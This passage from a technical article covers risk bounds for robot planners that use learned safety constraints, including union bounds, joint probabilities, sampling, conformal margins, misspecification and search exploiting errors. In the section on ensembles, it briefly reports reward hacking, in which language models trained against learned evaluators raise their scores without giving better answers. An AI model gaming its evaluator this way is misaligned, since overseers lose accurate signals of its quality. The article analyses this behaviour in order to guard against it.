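| Cup | 0.00 / 0.0 | 0.00 / 1.3 | 0.00 / 3.5 | 0.00 / 4.7 |
| Car | 1.74 / 0.4 | 0.32 / 58.8 | 0.07 / 64.8 | 0.04 / 66.3 |
| Quadrotor, boxes | 3.23 / 1.6 | 0.46 / 81.1 | 0.19 / 86.6 | 0.14 / 87.2 |
| Quadrotor, tree | 0.59 / 0.7 | 0.06 / 11.1 | 0.00 / 31.4 | 0.00 / 37.8 |
| Arm | 1.40 / 0.7 | 0.16 / 57.3 | 0.01 / 70.6 | 0.00 / 73.5 |

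Without a buffer, the learned constraints were wrong about fewer than 5% of states in every task. Adding one removed most of the dangerous errors, but in three of the tasks even a buffer of one standard deviation unnecessarily ruled out more than half of the states. Most of these states were far from the demonstrations, where σ is large. An earlier method, which approximates the forbidden region with a few boxes, wrongly classified 14.9% of states as safe in the tree task. It made no errors in the task with two boxes, where it was given the shape in advance.

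A buffer of 2.33 standard deviations gives a per-step guarantee with δ = 0.01, so the table doesn't test the planner, which uses the joint probability. The evidence for the planner is eleven plans, five for the car and six for the quadrotor near the tree. Chou and colleagues required a safety probability of at least 90%, and all eleven plans satisfied the true constraint. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the car plans shared one learned constraint and the quadrotor plans shared another. If either constraint had been wrong in an important place, several plans might have failed together, so the eleven successes are closer to two independent tests than to eleven.

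Qiu and colleagues have since made learned constraints more accurate by actively choosing demonstrations, but their 2025 tests also scored separate states rather than whole plans.

### Testing the whole trajectory against sampled constraints

If the posterior isn't normal, the integral may have no convenient form. The planner can then sample, as in the earlier corridor simulation. It draws N whole constraints from the posterior, checks the complete trajectory against each, and counts a draw as a failure if any step violates that constraint.

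For a Gaussian process, a draw only needs the values of g at the K points of the path. The computer finds a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ, generates K independent standard normal numbers w, and computes z = μ + Aw. The path passes if every entry of z is at most zero. The matrix A gives the K values the correlations in Σ, so when one point is forbidden in a draw, its neighbours often are too.

How many draws are enough? Suppose that the plan's true risk under the posterior is greater than Δ. Each draw then passes with a probability below 1 − Δ, and all N pass with a probability below (1 − Δ)^N. If N is large enough that

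(1 − Δ)^N ≤ α,

a plan with a risk above Δ has at most a probability α of passing every test. Solving for N gives log α / log(1 − Δ), rounded up:

| Risk to rule out (Δ) | Draws for 95% confidence | Draws for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 135 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |

The horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so a longer trajectory needs the same number of draws, though it takes longer to check and may fail more often. The engineer can still claim a risk below 1% with 95% confidence if one of 473 draws fails, or two of 628.

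The 95% confidence level accounts for the chance that the random draws are unrepresentative, and more computing time can bring it as close to 100% as the engineer likes. The 1% risk reflects the posterior's uncertainty about the constraint, which only more data about the constraint can reduce.

Confirming a very small risk this way takes many draws. For the 0.0022% in the example from Axelrod and colleagues, 95% confidence would require about 136,000 draws without a failure, whereas the shadows need six collision checks per obstacle. A very small sample can rule out only large risks. Engineers often train an ensemble of perhaps five networks and treat them as draws from a posterior. Even if the networks were true independent draws, a plan that satisfied all five could still have a risk of up to 45% at the same confidence level.

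These numbers apply to a plan that the planner chose without looking at the draws. If it searches for a plan that passes a particular set of draws, it will tend to find one that suits those draws better than the rest of the posterior. The simplest remedy is to test the finished plan on a fresh set. Alternatively, scenario optimisation accounts for the search. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use a theorem from this field for convex problems with d adjustable parameters. If k of the N samples fail, the risk is at most Δ with confidence 1 − α, provided that

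C(k + d − 1, k) × Σ_i C(N, i) Δ^i (1 − Δ)^(N−i) ≤ α,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k + d − 1 and C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items out of n. With no failures and one parameter, this reduces to (1 − Δ)^N ≤ α. With ten parameters, ruling out a 1% risk with 95% confidence takes about 1,570 samples instead of 299.

Prashant and Easwaran apply the theorem to a trained policy. They run it 1,000 times and label each run as a whole, so they can use rules that can't be checked one state at a time, such as a limit on a vehicle's average speed. They calculate lower and upper bounds on the chance of a violation from the labels, along with a strict and a generous estimate of the region where the policy is safe. A second phase of training then focuses on states inside the generous estimate but outside the strict one.

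In CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole, the bounds fell from 21% and 48% after the first phase to 10% and 15% after the second. In Ant, a four-legged walking task, they fell from 11% and 41% to 9% and 18%. With ordinary further training, they were 21% and 43% in CartPole and 20% and 45% in Ant.

They calculate these bounds with a simplified formula, which should be treated with some caution. For 1,000 runs with no violations and one parameter, the formula gives a risk of zero, while the theorem gives an upper bound of 0.69% at their confidence level of 99.9%.

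Their samples are also trajectories. Each run has new randomness, but the same rule labels every run. If that rule were a learned constraint with an error, all 1,000 labels would depend on that error, and more runs would not reveal it. To cover both kinds of uncertainty, each run would need its own noise and its own constraint, drawn from the posterior and fixed throughout the run. If 299 such runs of a finished plan contained no violation, the engineer could claim with 95% confidence that the total risk is below 1%, without choosing β and ε.

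## How tight each guarantee is

All of these methods can keep a robot's total risk at 1%, but some make it far more cautious than others. One measure of this caution is the safety margin each method requires, in standard deviations of the posterior. In the corridor, the robot's best estimate of the speed limit is 1.0 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, and the margin is the gap between that estimate and the robot's speed.

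### The margin for a single unknown

For a robot at constant speed, the joint calculation requires the same margin for a run of any length, because every step depends on the same comparison. The union bound gives each step a risk of 1%/T, so its margin grows with the number of steps:

| Steps | Joint margin | Union-bound margin | Speed under the union bound | True risk at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
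| 1 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 0.767 m/s | 1% |
| 10 | 2.33 | 3.09 | 0.691 m/s | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2.33 | 3.72 | 0.628 m/s | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 2.33 | 4.26 | 0.574 m/s | 0.001% |

At 1,000 steps the union bound overstates the risk by a factor of 1,000 but slows the robot by only 25%. The tail of a normal distribution falls off so fast that a slightly wider margin removes most of the remaining risk. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) makes the same point about robot paths. Widening the margin by only about 20% reduces a risk from 0.1% to 0.01%, so a planner that badly overestimates the risk may still find a path that is only a little longer.

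A planner that overestimates risk may also find no path at all. Suppose a robot has to drive between two straight walls with 30 cm of clearance on either side. Its estimate of each wall's position has a standard deviation of 10 cm. If the planner counts each wall's error once, it needs 26 cm on each side for a total risk of 1%, and the robot can go through. If it adds up the risk from both walls over 100 steps, it needs 39 cm and has to send the robot another way. In one of the environments that Janson and colleagues tested, the best path switched among three routes as the allowed risk rose from 1% to 20%. A planner that overestimates risk by a factor of 20 could easily pick the wrong route.

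The small difference in margins also depends on the posterior for the speed limit being normal. A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation has heavier tails. It would raise the joint margin only to 2.6 standard deviations, but the union bound over 1,000 steps would require 27.7. That margin is 2.77 m/s, which exceeds the estimated limit of 1.0 m/s, so the robot could not move.

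### When the union bound is the tighter one

Counting the constraint error once isn't always better. Suppose a delivery robot has learned how much each of ten features, such as its speed, its noise and its distance from people, contributes to discomfort. A step is forbidden if

θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θ₁₀φ₁₀(x) > b,

where φ₁, …, φ₁₀ are the features of state x, b is a known limit, and the ten weights θ have a joint normal posterior with mean μ and covariance Σ. The predicted discomfort at x is μᵀφ(x), and its standard deviation is s(x) = √(φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x)).

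A common confidence set for the weights is the ellipsoid

(θ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − μ) ≤ r².

For normally distributed weights, the left-hand side has a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom. The ellipsoid contains the true weights with probability 99% if r² is 23.2, so r is about 4.82. If the ellipsoid contains them, the true discomfort at every state is at most r × s(x) above the prediction, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. A robot that keeps a margin of 4.82 standard deviations everywhere therefore has a total risk of at most 1%, however long it drives.

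For a trip of 100 steps, the union bound requires a margin of only 3.72 standard deviations, compared with 4.82 for the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's margin is wider because it covers every combination of features the robot could encounter, including those that never occur on this trip. A single check at 4.82 standard deviations has a risk of about 0.73 in a million, and 1% divided by that is about 13,800, so the union bound is tighter for trips with up to roughly 14,000 checks.

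This crossover depends heavily on the number of unknown weights:

| Unknown weights | Margin from a 99% ellipsoid | Checks at which the union bound needs the same margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.58 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.03 | 8 |
| 5 | 3.88 | about 195 |
| 10 | 4.82 | about 13,800 |
| 20 | 6.13 | about 23 million |

If the engineer knows the number of steps in advance, both margins are valid and the robot can use the smaller one. If not, the ellipsoid has the advantage of not limiting the length of the trip.

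The joint calculation is never worse than the union bound or the ellipsoid, because it considers only the checks on the actual path and accounts for their overlap. But it may not be much better. If the robot makes ten checks whose errors are independent, the joint margin is 3.089 and the union bound's is 3.090, because there is almost no double counting to remove. The ellipsoid is exact when the path tests the weights in every possible direction.

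The number of weights that matter can also be smaller than the number the robot has learned. If seven of the ten features are zero throughout a trip, errors in their weights have no effect, and an ellipsoid for the other three weights gives a margin of 3.37. This is smaller than the union bound's margin when there are 27 or more checks.

### How many different questions a path asks

The trajectory risk depends on how many effectively different tests of the constraint the trajectory contains, not on how many steps it has. When every step has the same risk, we can measure this number by dividing the trajectory risk by the per-step risk. A trajectory of 100 steps counts as one test for the corridor robot, about 22 with the beta-distributed violation rate, and 100 for the robot that crosses 100 floor tiles, one of which is forbidden.

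For a constraint that varies smoothly from place to place, the number of questions depends mostly on distance. Take the Gaussian-process constraint g from earlier, on a path far from any data, and suppose that the path keeps a constant margin of m standard deviations. The robot can be in violation only if it starts in a forbidden place or enters one later. Rice's formula, a standard result on how often a random curve crosses a level, gives the expected number of entries over a distance L, so

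P(any violation) ≤ Φ(−m) + (L/2πℓ) × e^(−m²/2),

where ℓ is the length scale. With ℓ = 1 m, the margins for a total risk of 1% are as follows:

| Path length | Counting entries | Union bound, checks every 1 cm | Union bound, checks every 1 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.60 | 3.72 | 4.26 |
| 10 m | 3.21 | 4.26 | 4.75 |
| 100 m | 3.84 | 4.75 | 5.20 |

The margins in the second column are those that the union bound would require for about 2, 15 and 160 separate checks.

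These numbers also depend on the per-step risk. At a per-step risk of 1%, the 10 m path had a trajectory risk of about 11%, making it equivalent to 11 questions instead of 15. With a wider margin, only a high, narrow peak of g can reach the forbidden level, so fewer neighbouring points are forbidden together. Correlated normal errors behave more like independent ones far out in the tails, so the union bound overestimates the risk by less there.

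### Measured looseness

Janson and colleagues measured how far the usual approximations are from the true risk. In their simulations, a controller steers a robot back towards a planned path while random disturbances and sensor noise push it off. The obstacles are known exactly, so the results concern fresh noise, not uncertainty about a constraint. The violations are still correlated, because a robot that has drifted to one side is usually still there a moment later.

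The first test used two paths, for two kinds of simulated robot, each with a true collision risk of about 1%, and varied the number of waypoints at which the risk was calculated. Even with few waypoints, adding the risks and multiplying the chances of safety both overestimated the collision risk by hundreds of percent. With more waypoints, the sum rose past 100%, while the risk estimate from multiplying levelled off at 100%.

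They then averaged over 400 planning runs in each of several settings, with a target risk of 1%. In the first setting below, the robot moves in two dimensions and its controller sets its velocity. In the second, the robot moves in three dimensions and its controller sets its acceleration. The conditional product is the method by Patil and co-authors, which approximates the risk at each waypoint given that the robot has stayed safe until then.

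| Estimate of the collision risk | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation (true risk) | 1.01% | 0.66% |
| Sum of waypoint risks | 22.67% | 12.26% |
| Product assuming independence | 20.35% | 11.68% |
| Conditional product | 2.04% | 0.59% |

Judging by the first column, a run with a collision overlapped an obstacle at about 22 waypoints on average. This is only a rough estimate, because the calculation also simplifies the shapes of the obstacles, which makes the individual waypoint risks inexact. The conditional product was much closer to the true risk, though it was twice that risk in one setting and slightly below it in the other.

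In 2020, Frey and colleagues found similar errors for a simulated car in randomly generated surroundings, again with noise in its motion and sensors. In 50 scenarios with plans designed to keep the risk below 10%, the true risk averaged 3.2%, while the sum over time steps averaged 52%. The sum's median error was 1,162% of the true risk, compared with 41% for their own method, which counts only entries into collision. But their method was less dependable as a bound, because its estimate was more than 5% below the simulated risk in 14% of the scenarios, which never happened with the sum.

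An experiment by Paiola and colleagues is closer to a learned constraint. A round robot follows one of three paths past a round obstacle. Each simulated trial draws the obstacle's position once, so the position error is the same at every step. Over 30 combinations of path and uncertainty, the sum of the risks at 50 waypoints, capped at 100%, had a root-mean-square error of about 12 percentage points. The error was about 52 points for a grid map that treated its cells as independent.

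The result for the sum depended on the choice of 50 waypoints. With many more, the capped sum was 100% even for the safest case, and with 25 it fell below the true risk on the straight path. At that spacing the waypoints were slightly further apart than the combined width of robot and obstacle, so the sum left out some of the ground the robot covered. (Their formula for the risk at each waypoint is also approximate, and can be too low by itself.)

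A joint method can come much closer to its limit. Brudermüller and colleagues tested theirs on a robot that had to pass a stationary obstacle whose position was uncertain. The planner rejected any path that hit the obstacle in too many of the sampled positions. They ran the planner 100,000 times for each of ten risk limits and two sample sizes, and tested every finished path on 10,000 new obstacle positions. About 95% of the paths met the risk limit, which was the confidence level they had asked for.

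Most of the remaining caution came from the small number of samples. With a 5% limit and 95% confidence, the rule lets a path fail in at most 1 of 100 sampled positions, or 38 of 1,000. For a normally distributed quantity, these correspond to margins of 2.33 and 1.77 standard deviations, while 1.64 would be enough if the risk were known exactly.

In a second test, with three clusters of possible obstacle positions, the average true risk was 2.6% under a 5% limit and 16.4% under a 20% limit. Raising the limit shortened the average motion by about 40%, so the robot gains from using its full risk allowance. Brudermüller and colleagues didn't run the union bound on these tasks, so their results don't show how much slower the robot would have been with it.

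### One score for the whole run

Conformal prediction sets a margin from past errors and doesn't need a normal posterior. An engineer collects n calibration runs, measures the true constraint on each, and scores each one, for example by the largest amount by which the learned constraint was too permissive at any step. If the next run is exchangeable with these, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 runs. The chance that it exceeds all the earlier scores is therefore at most 1/(n + 1). With 99 calibration runs, a margin equal to the largest score gives a total risk of at most 1%, whatever the horizon.

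The engineer could instead calculate a separate margin for each step and combine them with the union bound, but this would reduce speed and require more data. Over 100 steps, each margin could have at most a 0.01% probability of failing, which requires 9,999 calibration runs. With only 99, no finite margin would provide the guarantee.

A weakness of the single score is that one difficult step, where errors are usually large, sets the margin for all the others. The engineer can reduce this effect by dividing each error by the size the learner expected at that step. In either version, the 1% is an average over both the possible sets of calibration runs and the next run.

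Exchangeability is also hard to satisfy when the constraint is learned. If all 99 runs take place in one corridor, they all measure the same wrong speed limit. They are good evidence about that corridor but not about the next one, where the learner may have made a different mistake. And if people could easily measure the true constraint, the robot might not have needed to learn it.

### What the calculations cost

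The union bound is popular largely because it is fast to compute. Paiola and colleagues calculated the sum for all 30 cases in about 7 milliseconds, while simulating 10,000 trials for each took 29 seconds, about 4,000 times as long. For the car, Frey and colleagues needed 39 seconds for 1,000 simulated runs, about 0.07 seconds for the sum, and about 0.35 seconds for their own method.

Janson and colleagues sped up simulation with importance sampling, which pushes the simulated robot towards the obstacles and gives each run less weight the more unlikely the push was. They also used the fast approximations to reduce the random error in their estimates. To estimate a 1% risk to within a tenth of its value with 95% confidence, ordinary simulation takes about 38,000 runs. Their planner used about 2,000 on average to find a complete path, and took between 5 and 14 seconds in the settings with full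 timings, not counting calculations it could do in advance.

Fewer samples can be enough if the planner uses a wider margin. On a real robot arm, Brudermüller and colleagues' method planned three times a second with 100 samples and a horizon of 60 steps.

The amount of computation depends on the form of the learned constraint. With ten weights, the ellipsoid calculation takes roughly a hundred multiplications per state. Testing a path of 1,000 steps against 299 sampled constraints takes 299,000 checks, which a computer can run in parallel. The joint calculation for a Gaussian process also has to build and factorise a covariance matrix for all the points on the path, and the work of factorising it grows with the cube of the number of points.

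A planner doesn't need the expensive calculation for every path. For any dependence between steps, the trajectory risk is at least the largest per-step risk and at most the sum:

max(δ₁, …, δ_T) ≤ P(any violation) ≤ δ₁ + … + δ_T.

The planner can accept a path immediately if the sum is within the limit, and reject it if any single step exceeds the limit. Only the remaining paths need a joint calculation or a simulation.

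| Method | What it assumes | Dependence on the horizon T | When it is tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound over steps | A valid risk for each step; any dependence between steps | The bound grows in proportion to T; with normal errors, the margin grows roughly with the square root of log T | Two violations rarely occur in the same run |
| Product of the chances of safety | Independent steps | Approaches 100% as T grows | Fresh, independent noise at each step; otherwise it may be too high or too low |
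| Confidence ellipsoid | A set that contains the true constraint with a stated probability | None, but the margin grows with the number of unknowns | The path tests the constraint in nearly every direction |
| Shadows around obstacles | A probability distribution for each obstacle's position | None, but the bound adds up over obstacles | The robot's region covers nearly everything outside the shadows, and errors for different obstacles rarely coincide |
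| Confidence set plus noise, β + Tε | The confidence set above, and a limit on the noise risk at each step | Only the noise term grows | The confidence set fits the path closely, and noise rarely causes two violations in one run |
| Joint normal probability | A correct, jointly normal posterior | Grows with the new ground covered, not with the number of checks | Always, apart from numerical error |
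| Sampling whole constraints | Independent draws from a correct posterior, made after the plan is fixed | None in the number of draws; computing time grows with T | There are many draws |
| Conformal score for the whole run | Calibration runs exchangeable with the next run | None in the number of runs | Scores are rarely tied |

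## When the posterior is wrong or the planner exploits its errors

All of these guarantees depend on probabilities the learner supplies. If the learner estimates a step's risk at 1% when it is 10%, the union bound adds the wrong numbers and a joint calculation integrates over the wrong distribution. This can happen because the learner's model leaves out something the true constraint depends on. It can also happen because the planner searches so many options that it finds the ones whose risk the learner has misestimated.

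### A feature the learner leaves out

Suppose the safe speed in the corridor depends on the floor. The limit is 1.0 m/s when the floor is dry and 0.7 m/s when it is wet. The demonstrators know this, but the learner records only their speeds. It assumes a single limit L and treats each demonstration as a measurement of L with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. The learner's model is misspecified because its family of constraints does not include the true one.

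If one demonstration in ten takes place on a wet floor, the measurements average 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97 m/s, and the posterior settles there. A robot that drives 2.33 standard deviations below that value, for a stated risk of 1%, then does the following:

| Demonstrations | Standard deviation of the posterior | Robot's speed | Excess over the wet limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032 m/s | 0.90 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
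| 100 | 0.010 m/s | 0.95 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 10,000 | 0.001 m/s | 0.97 m/s | 0.27 m/s |

The robot always stays below the limit on a dry floor and always exceeds it on a wet one, so if a tenth of its runs are on wet floors, it violates the limit throughout those runs. More demonstrations make these violations worse because the robot becomes more certain of a limit that is wrong for both floors and reduces its margin.

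The earlier methods don't help. With 100 demonstrations, the wet limit is 27 standard deviations below the posterior mean, so a planner that samples limits from the posterior will practically never draw one that low. The union bound over 100 steps only slows the robot to 0.93 m/s.

The error has two parts. If θ̂ is the learner's estimate, θ is the truth and θ̃ is the value that best explains the data under the learner's assumptions, then

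θ̂ − θ = (θ̂ − θ̃) + (θ̃ − θ).

More data shrinks the first part but not the second. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this split to a learned reward when the expert is slightly mistaken about the task or behaves more randomly than the learner assumes. For instance, if the expert is half as sensitive to reward as the learner assumes, the learner will infer reward weights half as large as the true ones.

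A learner can also miss a constraint because it is wrong about what the expert wants. In the earlier example, the expert's repeated detour was strong evidence that the direct path was forbidden. If the learner wrongly believed that the direct path was worth only 2 instead of 10, it would conclude that the expert had no interest in that path, and it would learn almost nothing from the detours about whether the path was forbidden.

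Such mistakes are hard to avoid. Skalse and Abate argue in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour is much more complex than any current model of it. Their 2023 summary of that work, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, reports that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong assumption about how the environment works or how heavily the expert discounts the future.

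### Evidence from learned constraints

The feature missing from a learned constraint can be the history of earlier events. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) tested constraints that depend on the order of events. In one simulated task, an agent must always avoid red regions and must avoid blue regions until it has reached a green one. A constraint that evaluates each state separately can't express this, because the same blue state is forbidden before the agent reaches a green region and allowed afterwards.

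Cho and colleagues compared their method with five earlier ones on four tasks and gave every method the measurements that the true constraint uses. Three of the earlier methods learn constraints on single states and actions, and the other two learn rewards for behaviour with several stages. In new environments, the earlier methods violated the true constraint in more than 85.9% of episodes, except for one reward learner on one task, where it often got stuck at the start. These rates include failures of the policy as well as errors in the constraint, so they don't measure misspecification alone. But they show that having the right measurements isn't enough if the learner can't combine them correctly.

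A learner can also recover a different constraint from the one its designers intended. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider an expert who drives a car around trees. The expert avoids hitting the trees, and also avoids every state from which a crash is inevitable, such as heading for a trunk too fast to turn away. Control engineers call this larger set of states the backward reachable tube. Qadri and colleagues prove that, with perfect optimisation and an expert whose behaviour covers all the safe states, inverse constraint learning recovers the whole tube instead of only the collisions.

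The tube depends on the vehicle. The experiments used a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, with about 200 demonstrations from an agile version and about 200 from a sluggish one. The sluggish car had the larger tube, and the learned constraints roughly matched the tubes computed by a numerical solver.

If an agile robot uses a constraint learned from a sluggish one, it avoids states that would be safe for it. If a sluggish robot uses a constraint learned from an agile one, the learned set is little more than the obstacle itself. A planner that looks far enough ahead can still keep the sluggish robot safe, because any path that avoids the obstacle forever must also avoid the tube. But a controller that checks only the next state could let the robot enter the tube, where no action would prevent a crash.

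An earlier paper, *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024), found that differences between the training and deployment environments can make inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements. It proposed training the policy against an opponent that represents errors in the dynamics. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later compared learning a constraint with learning a correction to the reward. The correction takes less data to learn, but it may fail to keep the agent safe in a new environment. Transferring the constraint itself can reduce this problem.

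### Ensembles that share a mistake

Engineers often train several models on the same data and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. This works for mistakes that differ between the models, but if none of them has a feature for wet floors, they will all agree on about 0.97 m/s even when the floor is wet.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what averaging can and can't remove. They study language models that score the quality of answers, but the algebra applies equally to models that score the cost of a step. Suppose that model j has the error c + u_j, where c is common to all J models and the u_j are independent with equal variance. Then

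variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

The shared error c doesn't appear in the second line, so the models can agree closely and still all be wrong. No statistic computed from the scores alone can detect c, because if we add some amount to the true quality of each answer and subtract it from every model's error, all the scores stay the same. We therefore can't tell from the models' outputs whether wet floors are safe and the models are right, or wet floors are dangerous and the models share an error.

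If any two models' errors have correlation ρ, J models are worth J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four models were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. (The true figure may be somewhat higher. They measured errors against another learned model, and noise in that reference looks exactly like an error that all the models share.)

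Some ensembles limit how much their members can disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that share a single large network and differ only in their final layers, which have 20,480 trainable parameters in total. Their scores for the same answers still varied substantially, but that variation reflects differences between the final layers. A mistake in the shared network could affect all ten models.

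*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) warns that all the members of an ensemble may err in the same way on answers unlike their training data. The warning builds on *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023), which found that ensembles generalised better if their members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. Even then, language models trained against the ensemble raised their scores without giving better answers, because all the members had similar weaknesses.

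### How a search finds the errors

A planner can also make a small error rate misleading by looking for the best option. Suppose that a robot has 1,000 forbidden options, each more rewarding than anything it is allowed to do. The learner wrongly marks each one as safe with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance that it gets at least one wrong is

1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%,

and on average it gets ten wrong. A planner that picks the most rewarding option marked safe will then pick a forbidden one. If it faces the same choice at each of 100 steps, it will pick the same option every time and commit 100 violations. The errors are independent across options, but the planner's choice turns one of them into a fully shared error across steps.

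If the learner's mistakes were perfectly correlated across options, the chance of at least one error would be only 1%, as with steps, but when an error did occur, the learner would mark all 1,000 options as safe.

The example depends on the forbidden options being the rewarding ones. If there were also 9,000 allowed options, all correctly marked, about 10 of the 9,010 options marked safe would be forbidden. If reward were also unrelated to safety, the planner's choice would have only about a 0.1% chance of being forbidden.

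Reward and danger often go together, since there is little need to forbid things that nobody would gain from doing. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the correlation between reward and violation rate for seven methods on a simulated locomotion task. Moving faster earned more reward, so the correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.81 for speeding violations, compared with −0.27 to 0.22 for violations of a tilt limit. A planner on this task would therefore tend to exploit errors in the speed limit much more than errors in the tilt limit.

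The 1% in the 1,000-option example is a pointwise error rate, which is correct for any single option chosen in advance. A planner that chooses after seeing the learner's marks needs a uniform bound, which holds for all the options at once. For normal errors and a total risk of 1%, the union bound provides one by widening the margin from 2.33 to 4.26 standard deviations, as it does for 1,000 steps. With infinitely many states, a uniform bound needs an assumption that links them, such as the confidence ellipsoid's assumption of a limited number of weights.

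Afrin and Shihab derive a similar result for learned scores. If the error of the averaged score has a standard deviation of s and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the best-scoring of K candidates is overrated on average by at most

s × √(2 log K),

apart from any constant error that affects all the candidates equally. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises this limit by 73%. Averaging an unlimited number of models with a correlation of 0.56 lowers it by only 25%, so a more thorough search can easily cancel the benefit of an ensemble.

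The result also covers an adaptive search, but only if the errors remain well behaved given the results of its earlier steps. A policy trained against a learned cost for millions of steps may break this condition, because it learns where the cost is wrong.

### Why an exact posterior survives the search

A Bayesian can object that this problem comes from using the wrong probabilities. Let D be the learner's data and π(D) the plan that the planner picks after seeing it. If the planner accepts only plans whose posterior risk is at most Δ, then for any data

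P(π(D) violates the constraint | D) ≤ Δ.

Averaging over the data gives an overall risk of at most Δ as well. The number of plans the planner rejected doesn't affect this bound, because the posterior already takes all the data into account and the search adds no information about the true constraint.

Suppose a robot can choose among 1,000 corridors. Their speed limits are normally distributed with a mean of 1.0 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, and the robot has one estimate of each limit, with an independent error that has the same standard deviation. It picks the corridor with the highest estimate, which is 1.46 m/s on average. If it takes that estimate at face value and subtracts 2.33 standard deviations of the error, it drives at 1.23 m/s. But the highest estimate is probably high partly because of luck. The posterior mean for that corridor's limit is halfway between 1.0 and 1.46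 m/s, or 1.23 m/s, so the robot has almost an even chance of exceeding the limit.

The table compares this with a uniform margin and with the exact posterior. The last column shows what would happen if every corridor had the same limit of 1.0 m/s but the Bayesian robot still assumed that the limits varied.

| How the robot sets its speed | Average speed | Risk if the limits vary as assumed | Risk if every limit is 1.0 m/s |
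|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate minus a pointwise margin (2.33) | 1.23 m/s | 48% | more than 99.99% |
| Estimate minus a uniform margin (4.26) | 1.03 m/s | about 0.5% | 1% |
| Exact posterior for the chosen corridor | 1.06 m/s | 1% | 39% |

With the right prior, the Bayesian robot meets its 1% target despite having chosen from 1,000 corridors, and drives slightly faster than the uniform margin would allow. With the wrong prior, its risk is 39 times what it calculated. The uniform margin holds in both cases, because it depends only on the size of the errors. (With 1,000 estimates, the learner could notice that they vary less than its prior predicts. It has no such check on a feature that it doesn't record.)

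The Bayesian argument also requires an exact posterior, and most planners have only samples from one. A planner that searches against a fixed set of samples tends to find a plan that looks safe on those samples but can be riskier under the full posterior. If it tries 100 plans that are too risky, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing on every sample, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%.

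A fairly small increase in the number of samples can solve this problem. Ruling out a 1% risk with 95% confidence takes 299 samples for one plan and only 1,673 for a million plans at once, using a union bound that divides the 5% error probability equally among the plans.

If the samples come from a distribution that only approximates the posterior, drawing more of them won't reveal the approximation's errors. Suppose the approximation is accurate for 9,999 plans out of 10,000, but gives the last one a risk of 1% when the exact posterior gives it 50%. A plan picked at random will almost certainly have an accurate risk estimate, but a planner that searches for reward will pick the last plan if it is the most rewarding.

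The Gaussian-process constraint that Chou and colleagues learned for a quadrotor task with two boxes had such local errors. The learned boxes were hollow, since no safe demonstration can supply data from inside an obstacle. Ripples also appeared around them, because the model favours smooth functions and a box has sharp edges. A planner that checks only separate points along a path could in principle step over a thin forbidden shell and into the hollow.

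### What the remedies achieve and what they cost

The direct remedy for a missing feature is to widen the family of constraints. If the learner in the corridor records whether the floor is wet, it can use the same 100 demonstrations to allow 0.98 m/s on dry floors and 0.63 m/s on wet ones. The margin is wider on wet floors because only ten of the demonstrations took place there. Without those ten, the learner would have no data on wet floors, even if it recorded whether the floor was wet.

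Cho and colleagues built their wider family from temporal logic, which combines simple conditions with words such as "always" and "until". Their algorithm evolves formulas that every demonstration satisfies and that rule out the behaviour of earlier policies. For one example from each task, they measured how often runs that satisfied the learned formula broke the true constraint. The rates were 1.3%, 18.5%, 0% and 11.2%. The 18.5% rate comes from a task in which the agent must visit three regions in a fixed order.

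This test nearly isolates the error in the learned constraint. The overall results were sometimes much worse. On a task of inserting a peg into a tilted hole, the method violated the true constraint in 63.3% of episodes in new environments. Cho and colleagues attribute this partly to a training method that accepts small violations in exchange for reward, and partly to counting an episode as a failure if even one step violates the constraint.

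Wider families also make it easier to forbid too much. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) allows different experts to have different preferences. In its example, one expert likes grass and another likes rock. Because both avoid water, the algorithm correctly infers that water is forbidden, but it also forbids several ordinary tiles that neither happened to visit.

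Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a separate constraint from each of several vehicles and forbidding only the states that all of them forbid. This would remove much of the excess caution that comes from sluggish vehicles. It would also permit any state that even one learned constraint wrongly permits, so each added constraint could increase the number of unsafe states permitted.

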